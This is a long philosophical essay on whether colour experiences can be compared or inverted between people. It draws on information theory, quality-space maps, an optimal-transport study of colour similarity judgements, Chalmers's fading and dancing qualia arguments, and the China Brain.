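
H(X) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

H(A) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

H(X|A) = 10 − 3 = 7 bits

Her memory has kept three bits out of ten. If she uses only four colour words, each for two attractors, her report to Ben carries two bits. Her words cannot restore what her memory has lost, so in this model her report never carries more information about the experience than her memory does.

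Some of the seven lost bits may never have been part of her experience. Ji and colleagues assume only that the course of activity in working memory, together with the brain's wiring, determines the experience, so ten bits is an upper limit on what she experienced. Some of the 1,024 states might differ only in noise that Ana never experiences. If her experience depended on the attractor alone, her memory would have lost none of it. The model can therefore describe both sides of the dispute over Sperling's letters but doesn't settle the dispute.

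Neural activity that settles into a few patterns may also lose little of the information needed for a particular task. Ji and colleagues cite a 2012 study of the auditory cortex in mice, in which each local group of neurons jumped between at most three response patterns. A classifier identified sounds with 86.2% accuracy from these patterns and 87.3% from the full activity.

Entropy is not enough to compare two people, because it depends only on how well one state predicts another. If Ben thought of Beethoven whenever Ana thought of tennis, his thoughts would predict hers well without resembling them. Ji and colleagues therefore use Kolmogorov complexity, K(s|t), the length of the shortest program that produces s from t. Here s describes Ana's experience and t describes the information available to Ben. They prove an upper limit on how hard it is to reconstruct her experience from her words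 and his brain, and this limit rises with the difference between their brains. This fits the common impression that people like ourselves understand us better, although a high upper limit doesn't mean that the difficulty is high.

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how much experiences differ between people with inverted spectra. Suppose Ben's brain represents colours with the same numbers as Ana's but with every sign reversed, and that this makes his spectrum the inverse of hers. A one-line program can turn either set of numbers into the other, so by this measure the two experiences are almost the same.

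### Explaining what people say about experience

Critics can object that these accounts explain only why people say that experience is private and ineffable, and leave out the experience itself. A robot with gensyms could make the same reports and feel nothing. The light on the airport panel has no parts either, and nobody supposes it feels anything. Fazekas and Jakab recognise the problem and suggest further cognitive features that might distinguish atomic states with phenomenal character from those without it. Ji and colleagues say their model may not close the gap between physical processes and experience.

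Illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have phenomenal character. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, argues that critics beg the question if they assume that phenomenal character is real. He agrees that people have a powerful intuition that it is. But he thinks neuroscientists still know so little about consciousness that it is more rational, for now, to look for the causes of the illusion than to trust the intuition. If he is right, explaining why people believe and say such things about their experiences leaves nothing out.

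*Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns* defends realism by arguing that thinking and communicating require a non-conceptual format as well as concepts, and that sensory qualities are the obvious candidate. It concludes that illusionists need to offer an alternative, and says we don't find one when we consult our experience. This demand is reasonable, and unstructured states of Jakab's kind might meet it. The appeal to experience is less persuasive, because illusionists think introspection is misleading on exactly this point.

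Chrisley and Sloman's position lies between the two. They accept that nothing has all the properties qualia are supposed to have (being intrinsic, private, ineffable and immediately known), but they don't think this shows that qualia don't exist. Ancient people had false theories of gold but were still talking about gold. Similarly, "qualia" may refer to whatever states cause people to talk about qualia, provided those states are unified enough. If they are too varied, as the causes of talk about witches were, Chrisley and Sloman would conclude that humans have no qualia, although engineers might still build robots that have them.

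This position avoids a standard difficulty for illusionists, that only a conscious being seems able to have an illusion. Realists who use "qualia" to mean the feel itself, rather than whatever causes talk of qualia, can still object that Chrisley and Sloman have explained something else.

Even if these accounts leave out how experiences feel, they may weaken one argument that those feelings could be inverted between people. Ana can easily imagine that Ben's colours are inverted relative to hers, and philosophers often treat that ease as evidence that inversion is possible. A robot that tagged colours with gensyms and could reason about its own states would find a swap just as easy to imagine, whether or not it had any experiences to invert. If human minds have a similar design, Ana would find inversion easy to imagine even if it were impossible. Realists would then need other grounds for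 thinking it possible, such as Shoemaker's story of George.

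## Does its place among all other experiences fix what an experience is like?

When Ana described the chip to Ben over the phone, she said it was paler than the kitchen door and matched the tiles. She could have added that it was closer to blue than to yellow. Structuralism is the view that a complete set of such comparisons would leave nothing out, because an experience's relations to other experiences fix its phenomenal character.

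Shoemaker's definition explains likeness by its effects on one person's beliefs, so it doesn't apply directly to Ana and Ben. Structuralists can say that the two have the same experience if their experiences occupy the same position in matching patterns of likeness. Finding out whether the patterns match doesn't require fusing their brains.

### From mistakes to a map

A quality space is a map in which the distance between two experiences shows how unlike they are. A researcher can begin to draw one without asking anyone to describe an experience. Ana's success rates with her three turquoise chips are enough for a very small map. The researcher can run the model of noisy signals backwards, from her success rate P for two chips to the distance d between them:

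d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Neighbouring chips are about 0.6 apart, and A and C are about 1.2 apart, so all three lie on a straight line with B in the middle. Mapping a wider range of colours requires three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness.

Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, argues that the positions on the map belong to qualities, not to the stimuli that produce them. Two lights made of different wavelengths can look exactly alike, so people who place orange between red and yellow are not reporting a fact about wavelengths. We can also use the map to learn about the person's visual system. If Ana's discriminations vary in three independent ways, the states of her visual system must vary in at least three ways too, or the information would be lost before she could use it. Thomas Young reasoned this way in 1801. People can match any coloured light by mixing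 three primary lights, so he inferred that the eye has at least three kinds of colour receptor, now known as cones.

Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, builds his map from just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between stimuli that a person can detect. He thinks unconscious perceptions also have places on the map, because people can discriminate between stimuli they are not aware of seeing. He cites an experiment in which Raffman showed people neighbouring patches whose colours differed by less than they could consciously notice. When they judged two patches the same, they adjusted a disc to match them. Their settings moved steadily along the spectrum with the patches, so they were detecting differences they did not report.

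Rosenthal needs a separate theory of what makes a perception conscious. He says a perception is conscious when the person is aware of being in that state, and that this awareness determines what the experience is like. Awareness can be coarser than the perception, which would explain why close shades look the same when Ana sees them one after the other. Awareness can also be wrong. In an experiment by John Grimes, 18% of people failed to notice when a prominent object turned from green to red during an eye movement. Rosenthal thinks their visual state had changed to red while they were still aware of seeing green. If so, Ana and Ben could be in visual states with the same place on the map and still differ in phenomenal character, so a complete comparison would have to include their awareness of those states.

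### The same place in two people

People with normal colour vision disagree about which colour chip is pure green. Each person picks the same chip consistently, but Ben's choice may look bluish to Ana. Clark concludes that no stimulus can define a colour quality for everyone, because the stimulus that looks pure green varies from person to person. What people have in common is the pattern of relations among colours. He compares this to how an anatomist identifies the nose on different faces, by its position relative to other parts rather than by an exact shape.

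To make the comparison exact, let f pair each of Ana's colour experiences with one of Ben's. The pairing preserves the structure if, for every two of her experiences x and y,

D_Ben(f(x), f(y)) = D_Ana(x, y)

where D is the distance on each person's map. If exactly one pairing does this, a structuralist can say that x and f(x) have the same phenomenal character.

Clark similarly defines orange as a reddish yellow that is equally like red and yellow, complementary to turquoise, and so on for all its other relations. He uses the method Lewis took from Ramsey, but with "is similar to" as the basic relation instead of "causes". He thinks no cause or effect is unique to orange. The experience's causes and effects could change, and it would still be orange if it kept its place between red and yellow. Functionalists can still use his map of similarities if they measure its distances by what people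 can discriminate, since an experience's contribution to discrimination is part of its functional role.

### Four hues on a circle

Suppose a creature sees only four hues, which we call red, yellow, green and blue, equally spaced around a circle. The distance between two hues is the angle between them, so neighbours are 90° apart and opposites are 180° apart. Four rotations of the circle, counting the one that leaves it in place, preserve all these distances, and so do four reflections. That makes eight distance-preserving mappings in all, and they can move any hue to the place of any other. Each hue has two neighbours at 90° and one opposite at 180°, so the structure doesn't distinguish it from the others.

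If Ana and Ben were creatures of this kind, a structuralist would have eight equally good ways to pair their experiences. Some would pair her red with his green. Unequal gaps can reduce the number:

| Gaps from red to yellow, green, blue and back to red | Mappings that preserve all distances | Which hues can change places |
|---|---|---|
| 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | 8 | Any hue can take any place |
| 60°, 120°, 60°, 120° | 4 | Any hue can still take any place |
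| 60°, 60°, 120°, 120° | 2 | Only red and green |
| 60°, 80°, 100°, 120° | 1 | None |

In the last case, the six distances between pairs of hues are 60°, 80°, 100°, 120°, 140° and 180°. Because these all differ, any rearrangement of the hues would change the distance between at least one pair.

Rosenthal holds that no known sense has a quality space with an axis of symmetry. He also argues that a creature with a symmetrical space couldn't distinguish stimuli on one side of the axis from those on the other. The four-hue creature is a counterexample. Red and green have the same pattern of distances to the other hues, but they are 180° apart and the creature can easily distinguish them. Rosenthal's denial of undetectable inversion therefore depends on whether real quality spaces are asymmetrical.

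Clark lists several ways in which human colour space is asymmetrical. The most saturated yellow looks more like white than the most saturated red does. At dawn, reds and greens become visible before yellows and blues, so the dark end of the space widens towards red and green first. People are also better at detecting small differences in wavelength in some parts of the spectrum than in others. This last fact is weaker evidence, because it concerns how wavelengths correspond to places in the space. It affects the structure of the space only if it results in, say, a larger number of noticeable steps between red and yellow than between green and blue.

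The first two asymmetries rule out swapping red with yellow, but not swapping red with green while yellow and blue stay where they are. Ruling that out would require a difference between the red side of the space and the green side.

Very small differences raise another problem. If the four gaps are exactly 90°, structure doesn't settle which of Ben's hues matches Ana's red. If they differ by a few thousandths of a degree in the right way, only one hue matches. It is hard to believe that a difference nobody could notice determines whether her red is like his red or like his green. A structuralist could say that sameness comes in degrees, so that a nearly symmetrical space leaves the answer nearly open. But they would then have to give up the idea that every experience has one exact counterpart in another mind.

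### Matching people's colours without labels

When researchers compare two people's colour maps, they usually assume that a red patch gives both people corresponding experiences, which takes for granted an answer to the question about Ana and Ben. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, avoided this assumption by removing the colour labels and matching the maps using only the distances between colours within each map.

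The researchers recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind and whose answers on an online test supported this. Most of the second group probably had some form of red-green colour blindness. Everyone was shown pairs of colours from a set of 93 and judged how different the two colours in each pair looked. The set yields 4,371 pairs, including each colour with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time into one map.

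To align two maps they used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It searches for a table of matching weights Γ, where Γ(i, k) shows how strongly colour i on one map corresponds to colour k on the other. In its basic form, the search tries to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

The sum runs over all colours i and j on the first map and k and l on the second. It is small when colours that are close together on one map correspond to colours that are equally close on the other. Such a search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the researchers ran it 200 times with different settings and kept the best result. Only then did they restore the labels to see how many colours the method had matched with themselves. They repeated the procedure for 20 random pairs of groups, with these average results:

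| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was in the top three | Correct colour was in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The failure in the third row is surprising, because the typical and colour-blind maps are fairly similar by ordinary measures. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues present in detail, distances on the two maps had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. The mismatch probably came from reds and greens, which are close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one. An earlier comparison, in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*,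 also matched few colours (7.53%) despite a correlation of 0.57.

The success in the first row suggests that the typical colour map differs between its red and green sides. If swapping reds with greens had preserved the distances among typical people's colours as well as leaving them alone, the method should have chosen the swap in about half of the 20 pairs, and the correct colour could not have been among the top five matches 94% of the time. A person with typical vision whose colours were swapped in this way should therefore make slightly different judgements of how alike colours are.

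Such a person could still have been in the sample. Averaging 128 people's answers would hide one unusual set of judgements, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each. Individuals may differ considerably. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) describes later work by Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who co-led the 2025 study, in which some participants' colour experience seemed to fall between the typical and atypical forms.

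The philosopher Keith Allen objects, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, that two people's colour experiences could have matching structures and still differ throughout, as in spectrum inversion. This is a good objection to the claim that matching structures are enough for having the same experiences, but Kawakita and colleagues say only that a match is necessary. They note that language models can produce a colour map that aligns with the human one, but don't conclude that the models see colours. They also accept that judgements of likeness may partly reflect what people know about colours rather than how the colours look.

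They also conjecture that if two people's structures do not match, their experiences differ. It is less clear whether that applies to every colour. A person with red-green colour blindness lacks some of the contrasts Ana sees, but unless the rest of the map affects how each colour looks, it doesn't follow that a patch of blue on its own must look different to them.

### A map kept in memory

Hakwan Lau, Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming argued in 2022 that it does. They hold that what it is like to see turquoise depends on the brain's implicit memory of how turquoise relates to every other experience. Implicit memory is the kind used in skills such as cycling, where a rider remembers how to balance without being able to say how. On their account, someone who sees turquoise similarly knows how it compares with other colours without having to recall any of them.

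Two features of the sensory areas of the brain could make this possible. The first is smooth coding, in which similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons. Scarlet and crimson activate many of the same neurons, while blue activates a rather different group. The mantis shrimp, by contrast, appears to register colours as separate categories, so to it red would be no more like purple than like green. The second feature is sparse coding, in which any one stimulus activates only a small fraction of the neurons, so the active group can serve as an address for that stimulus. A mechanism that had learned the layout of these addresses would implicitly represent the quality space. Lau and his colleagues suggest that circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learn this layout in early life and keep updating it.

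A second process, perceptual reality monitoring, determines whether a sensory signal becomes conscious. The same visual areas can be active when Ana sees a chip, when she imagines one and when random noise disturbs them. The process estimates whether the signal reflects something that is there now. If the signal is classified as real, Ana has an ordinary conscious perception, and what it is like depends on its place in the remembered map. Errors in this process could explain why dreams and hallucinations seem real.

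Some of the evidence is encouraging. In macaques, largely separate groups of prefrontal neurons represent what the animal is seeing and what it is holding in working memory, a distinction the monitor would need. In another experiment, people imagined moving through a "space" of mixtures of two smells, and activity in part of their prefrontal cortex resembled the grid-like code that rodents use to track their location. But the experimenters had trained these people to navigate the space, and Lau and his colleagues admit that nobody knows whether the brain uses such a code unprompted. These findings suggest that the prefrontal cortex can store relations among experiences, but they don't test whether changing the stored relations would change how anything smells or looks.

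The theory is compatible with Ana's poor memory for exact shades. When she forgets a chip, she forgets where it was on the map but keeps the map itself. A change in the map would matter more. If a year of mixing paints taught her to distinguish many more blues, turquoise would have new neighbours, and on this theory it might look different to her even if she never noticed. Lau and his colleagues also expect everyone's quality space to be different, so Ana's and Ben's experiences would be nearly the same at best.

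### Does the whole map matter?

The 2022 proposal is one version of a more general idea. In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions by how much of the quality space affects a single experience.

On the instantiated relations view, people experience only the relations among things they are actually experiencing. A thermometer reading similarly has a place on a scale but doesn't display the rest of it. When Ana holds two chips, she experiences one as bluer than the other, but that relation is missing when she sees one chip alone. On the whole-structure view, every experience reflects the entire space, as the blue dot on a phone's map shows the user's position relative to everything else on it. Lau infers from this view that a creature that could only ever see one kind of flash would not see it as having any particular colour.

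Suppose an injury left Ben unable to see any shade of orange, without changing how his brain responds to turquoise. On the instantiated relations view, a turquoise chip seen on its own would look the same to him as before, but on the whole-structure view it would look different.

The whole-structure view also requires more of the brain. Theories that locate consciousness in the sensory areas can easily meet this requirement, because those areas already contain the network of connections that holds the map. What Fleming and Shea call lean theories can meet it too, since they need a further process only to let a sensory signal through or mark it as reliable. Other theories hold that a content becomes conscious by being copied in full into a global workspace or represented again in a higher-order thought. They have more difficulty, because the whole map would have to be copied too. Lau's theory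 is somewhere between the lean theories and these, and it faces a similar difficulty because it makes the feel of an experience depend on relations among prefrontal markers, not on the sensory states themselves.

How serious this is depends on the format of the copy. Listing the distance between every pair of Kawakita's 93 colours would take 4,278 numbers, but storing three coordinates for each colour would take only 279. The brain could then work out approximate distances from the coordinates when it needed them. The grid-like code that Lau and his colleagues describe might be one such compact format.

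Fleming and Shea propose altering the structure of an animal's sensory space, then stimulating its neurons directly to recreate the exact pattern that a particular stimulus caused before the change. If the whole structure matters, the experience should be different even though the pattern is the same. They mention a study that comes close, in which training strengthened the connections between two points in people's visual field and also changed how far apart other, untrained points appeared. That result doesn't show whether the whole structure matters, because the training may have altered the patterns of activity themselves. Even the ideal experiment would be hard to interpret, because an animal with a changed map would judge similarities differently whether or not the original experience had changed.

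Researchers can use quality spaces without settling any of this. An experimenter can use activity in either V4 or V1, an earlier visual area, to work out which colour someone is looking at. But only in V4 does the similarity between patterns of activity reflect how similar the colours look, which suggests that V4, but not V1, contributes to the experience of colour. Fleming and Shea point out that this method works even if structuralism is false.

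### Ninety-three teaspoons

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a flaw in Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. The same flaw threatens structuralism about experience. If we pair each of 93 teaspoons with a colour from Kawakita's set, and define the "distance" between two spoons as the distance between their colours, the spoons have exactly the structure of human colour space. Any set of the right size can have any structure, because we can always define a relation that produces it. If structuralists say only that Ana's experiences stand in some relation or other with a certain structure, they say little more than how many experiences she can have.

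Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, find a related problem with how many researchers assign structures to experience. These researchers take a set of qualities, choose a mathematical structure and check that the qualities satisfy its axioms. This test is too easy to pass, because on any set of qualities one can define a discrete topology, in which every quality stands apart from all the others, and also a non-discrete one. Both satisfy the axioms of a topology, but they can't both describe how the qualities are related in experience.

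To solve this, Kleiner and Ludwig propose that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of the experience changes exactly when the structure is not preserved. Ana's shades can be put in alphabetical order by catalogue name, but nothing in how the chips look to her corresponds to that order. If one chip in a pair is replaced so that the two no longer look as alike, she experiences a change, so likeness passes the test.

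This rules out arbitrary structures, but only by adding something besides structure. The relation has to be one that a person experiences, and the theory includes no purely structural account of what experiencing a relation is. Functionalists can instead reply to Newman by requiring the relation to be causal. Ana's experiences are close together because she confuses the chips that produce them, whereas the order of the teaspoons doesn't result from anyone confusing them.

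Holger Lyre, a philosopher at the University of Magdeburg, offers a solution for the brain: count only relations in space and time among neural events. Those relations are real whether or not anyone defines them. But someone still has to show which of them correspond to likeness between experiences. Researchers usually assume that some mapping between experience and the brain preserves structure, but Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, warns against taking this for granted.

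Requiring a real relation does not remove every unwanted match. Musical notes roughly form a circle, because a rising scale returns after an octave to a note that sounds like the first. If some creature discriminated among notes in exactly the same pattern as it discriminated among hues, a structuralist who looked only at the pattern within each sense would have to say that hearing a certain note is like seeing a certain colour. The natural reply is to include relations between the senses. For example, colours are more like other colours than like notes, and some notes seem brighter than others. Kawakita and colleagues expect that the more relations researchers include, the more uniquely they can characterise each experience. However, people may not be able to compare experiences consistently between senses. Fleming and Shea suspect that where they can't, the experiences do not belong to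 a single space.

### What do the relations relate?

Many philosophers feel that any map of this kind leaves something out. A relation needs things to relate, so it seems that red must have some character of its own before it can resemble orange. Chalmers objected that Clark's method did not explain the intrinsic nature of a colour experience. Clark agreed that it did not, but said that there is no such nature to explain.

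Clark's evidence comes from vision. In 1948 Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring of light that he could make brighter or dimmer. The brighter the ring, the darker the disc looked, although the light from the disc had not changed. When people adjusted one disc to match another, they roughly matched the ratio of the disc's brightness to the ring's, even if one disc sent out ten times as much light as the other. A television screen that looks grey when it is off can show a black hat when it is on, by adding light to the rest of the picture. Clark compares colour to weight, which depends on the pull of the Earth even though a bag of shopping seems to have its weight all by itself.

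These facts show that what a patch looks like depends on how its light compares with the light around it, but not that the resulting experience of grey consists in relations to other experiences. The comparison with weight even suggests the opposite, since the bag's weight depends partly on its mass, and Clark allows that mass may be intrinsic.

He also argues more directly that if orange were an intrinsic quality, its resemblance to red would be an accident of how our vision works, and the same orange might have looked more like blue. He finds that inconceivable, and most people would probably agree. But intrinsic properties can make relations necessary. If one stick is a metre long and another is two metres long, the second has to be longer, and this doesn't show that length is only a relation. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities can likewise say that orange resembles red because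 of what each is like.

The sticks also show where the two sides disagree. If everything in the world doubled in length overnight, including every ruler, all the ratios would stay the same. Some people think this would be a real but undetectable change, and others think it would be no change at all. Structuralists take the second view of colour experience. If every relation among Ben's experiences matches the corresponding relation among Ana's, they think the two people's experiences cannot differ in any other way. Their opponents think it is still an open question whether the experiences differ.

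Those opponents can look for evidence in whatever fills the places on the map. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity in 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. They could predict which colour a person was seeing from the recordings, because the responses varied little from one brain to another. If phenomenal character depends on the vehicle as well as its relations, that similarity gives some reason to think that Ana and Ben see turquoise alike. However, Bartels says that the results cannot reveal how it feels to see red.

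## Would a functional duplicate of a person have the same experiences?

Suppose engineers build a copy of Ana with a tiny silicon device in place of each neuron, and each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron would. The copy therefore calls the paint chip turquoise, says it looks more like blue than yellow, and forgets its exact shade within seconds, as Ana does. This copy is a functional duplicate of Ana. It has the same memory limits and the same map of similarities, and differs only in its material. If turquoise looks different to the copy, or if it has no experiences at all, then a perfect match in function does not determine how an experience feels.

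Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that the duplicate's experiences would be exactly like Ana's. He describes a functional organisation by listing a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on earlier states and outside input. To have the same experiences, Ana and her duplicate must also be in corresponding states at the time, since Ana's experiences differ when she is asleep and when she is awake.

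Chalmers's claim is about the laws of nature. He grants that a functional duplicate without experience is conceivable, and argues only that none could occur in our world. If he is right, experience always accompanies a certain organisation but need not be identical to it. Shoemaker wanted the stronger conclusion that no state could play the role of pain and feel like nothing, whatever the laws of nature were.

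### Replacing neurons one at a time

The fading qualia argument starts from the opposite assumption, that a silicon duplicate feels nothing. Chalmers imagines a person at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. The argument then runs:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a silicon device that does the same job, then another, until no neurons are left. The functional organisation never changes, and neither does anything the person says or does.
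2. The person has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end, so the experiences must either stop suddenly or fade.
3. If they stop suddenly, replacing a single neuron wipes out a whole scene, and surgeons could turn the scene on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.
4. If they fade, someone in the middle of the series sees pale pink and hears a distant rumble, while sincerely describing bright red uniforms and a roaring crowd.
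5. This person is rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything they are experiencing, with no way of finding out. It is more plausible that the experiences never faded.

In John Searle's version of the middle of the series, the patient knows that he is going blind and is horrified to hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief needs something new in the brain to correspond to it. The patient's remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, so nothing new in his brain corresponds to the horror.

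Some real patients are badly wrong about their experience, such as blind people with Anton's syndrome who claim to see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas the person in the middle of the series reasons as well as anyone. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Block objects that this begs the question, because if the experience has faded, the person's introspection is failing even though its functional organisation is unchanged. The objection is fair, but it commits Block to saying that the person has a fault that no test of their abilities could reveal.

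The argument does not rule out an inverted spectrum. If the experience of red gradually changed to that of blue along the series, the people in the middle would see intermediate colours just as vividly, and would be right about which things looked alike.

### Switching between two circuits

Chalmers uses a switch to rule out inversion. Suppose an apple looks red to Ana and blue to her duplicate, and a series of systems leads from one to the other in ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must make a difference that a single person would notice. The systems on either side of that step differ in at most a tenth of their parts.

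Surgeons then build a silicon copy of that tenth and install it in the head of the person before the step, next to the original circuit. Both circuits receive the same signals and so stay in corresponding states, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. If the two systems have different experiences, the apple's apparent colour changes with each flip of the switch, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance". But the rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit, so the person does not pause or look surprised, and insists that the apple has looked the same throughout. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention could miss so large a change. He keeps the replaced part small because, if it were half the brain, one could say that the switch had created a new person.

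He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain change constantly. If such details affected experience, our colour experiences might be shifting right now. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology can reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron, and that only a more drastic replacement would affect experience.

The argument leaves room for small inversions. For example, a dark red could become a very slightly darker red in ten steps that nobody would notice. Chalmers replies that colour experience probably depends on a small region of the brain, so one flip could replace all of it. Any hidden difference would then have to be small enough for a person to miss in one step. Such a difference could still exist, and when people have to compare from memory, they do worst with exact shades.

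### Remembering the colour before the switch

If Ana is the person with the switch, she can notice that the apple has turned blue only if she remembers how it looked a moment ago. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They think people recall how something looked by partly reactivating the processes that were at work when they saw it, rather than by retrieving a stored experience and comparing it with the present one.

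Those processes belong to the circuit that the switch replaces. After the flip, Ana sees a blue apple and remembers a blue apple. When the switch goes back, she sees red and remembers red. In both cases her memory matches her present experience, so she cannot notice a change. Van Heuveln and colleagues support this with a more extreme case, in which the switch destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a silicon one in the same functional state. The new brain would be exactly as it is even if the old one had never existed, so it could contain no sign that the colour had changed.

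This removes much of the absurdity. Ana is wrong only about how the apple looked to her a second ago, not about how it looks now. Dennett's coffee tasters might have made the same sort of mistake about how their coffee tasted six years earlier. It is still odd that her memory goes wrong at every flip of the switch, however hard she concentrates. Shoemaker's definition cannot settle the matter, because he counts a remembered experience only if the person remembers it correctly, and the two sides disagree about whether Ana does.

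Ordinary failures to notice change give the critics some further help. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque (2000) report that people often need many seconds, or even minutes, to find the one changing item in a display. But Simons and Rensink warn that people draw unsupported conclusions from this "change blindness". Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, points out that people who miss a change may not have experienced it, and were probably not attending to it if they did. They can also see the item change once someone points to it, whereas no hint would help Ana. The experiments show that people commonly miss large changes, but not that an attended change could be impossible to notice.

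### Two halves of one scene

Arnold Zuboff's replacement argument includes a case that does not depend on remembering an earlier colour. In *What Is a Mind?*, a surgeon replaces only the left half of the visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field, with a gadget that sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the original tissue did. Suppose this happens to Ana, who is holding a turquoise paint chip in each hand. If the gadget changed her colour experience, the chip on her left would look turquoise and the one on her right would look, say, red. She would see both at once and still say sincerely that they matched.

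Zuboff thinks this is absurd, and that it shows what is wrong with the usual inversion story. A complete inversion seems possible because everything changes together, including memories and mental images. But suppose that red depends on one chemical in the brain and blue on another, and that the two could swap roles without affecting anything else. Then they could swap on one side only. He adds that natural selection acts on what the visual system does, so it would not have favoured using the same chemical for seeing red, remembering it and imagining it, and experience would probably be incoherent if it depended on such details.

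In *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, Zuboff also claims more than Chalmers does, namely that sameness of function logically guarantees sameness of experience. He imagines a patient who wakes to learn that doctors have replaced half his visual cortex with a gadget that is a perfect functional substitute. The patient cannot complain that his sight has changed, because then the substitute would not be perfect. Zuboff adds that the patient's sight could not have changed without his complaining. This last step falls short of a proof because it relies on how people normally react when their sight goes wrong, whereas this patient could not complain whatever he saw.

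Still, the half-replaced cortex is harder to explain away than the switch, because a false memory of an earlier colour can't explain it. Someone who thinks the gadget could change Ana's experience must say that she attends to two very different colours side by side and has no tendency to judge them different. Shoemaker's definition rules that out, because it would count the two experiences as alike.

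### A nation with two-way radios

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a body whose hollow head contains many little men. Each has one simple task, and none needs to understand what the whole system is doing. In the version known as *The China Brain*, a billion people with two-way radios do this work for an hour and control an artificial body. If they reproduced Ana's functional organisation while she had a headache, functionalists would have to say that the system had a headache too, in addition to anything its billion members were feeling. Block found this very hard to believe, and many readers agree.

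Chalmers answers that 100 billion neurons do have headaches, though this is just as hard to believe as a crowd having one. He can also apply the fading qualia argument by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with tiny people who pass on the same signals. Anyone who thinks the resulting crowd feels nothing has to say whether the headache stopped suddenly or faded while the complaints continued.

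According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland instead calculated that the job would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, far too many for anyone's intuitions to be reliable. That is roughly the number of overall states that 100 million on-off switches can be in. It is so large because Block's people each carry out one line of a table that describes the whole system. If each person copied neurons instead, a billion people could do the job with about a hundred neurons each. The Churchlands' objection therefore works against the table version, while Chalmers's reply defends the version that copies neurons.

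### Does the material matter?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, presents as a challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anything except neurons could do precisely what neurons do. If they are right, Chalmers's principle might be true, but there would be no silicon duplicates for it to apply to.

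Mogensen grants that a silicon duplicate could exist and tries to show how it might lack experience without the experience ever having faded. Suppose the experience of watching the basketball game is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As surgeons replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, a little at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the person is having the vivid experience, but the person is definitely not having a dull one. So no one in the series definitely has a dull experience and calls it vivid.

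The reply requires experience to have borderline cases, which many philosophers deny. It also has to account for a case in which surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision. One would expect the patient to go blind but still hear the crowd, and so to be badly wrong about their experience after all. Mogensen answers that hearing and seeing are conscious only as parts of one overall pattern, so the patient cannot lose one and definitely keep the other. This view is consistent and shows that Chalmers's argument is not decisive, but it gives no independent reason to think that only neurons can support experience. It also doesn't help anyone who believes in inverted spectra, since on this account replacing neurons never changes an experience of red into one of blue.

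Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that experience depends on a system's physical wiring. It measures how much the system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. If a wire connects two lamps so that each copies the other's last state, each lamp acts on the other directly. A computer can follow the same rule by storing two numbers and having a processor swap them, but the numbers do not act on each other. Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in 2015 that an ordinary digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain.

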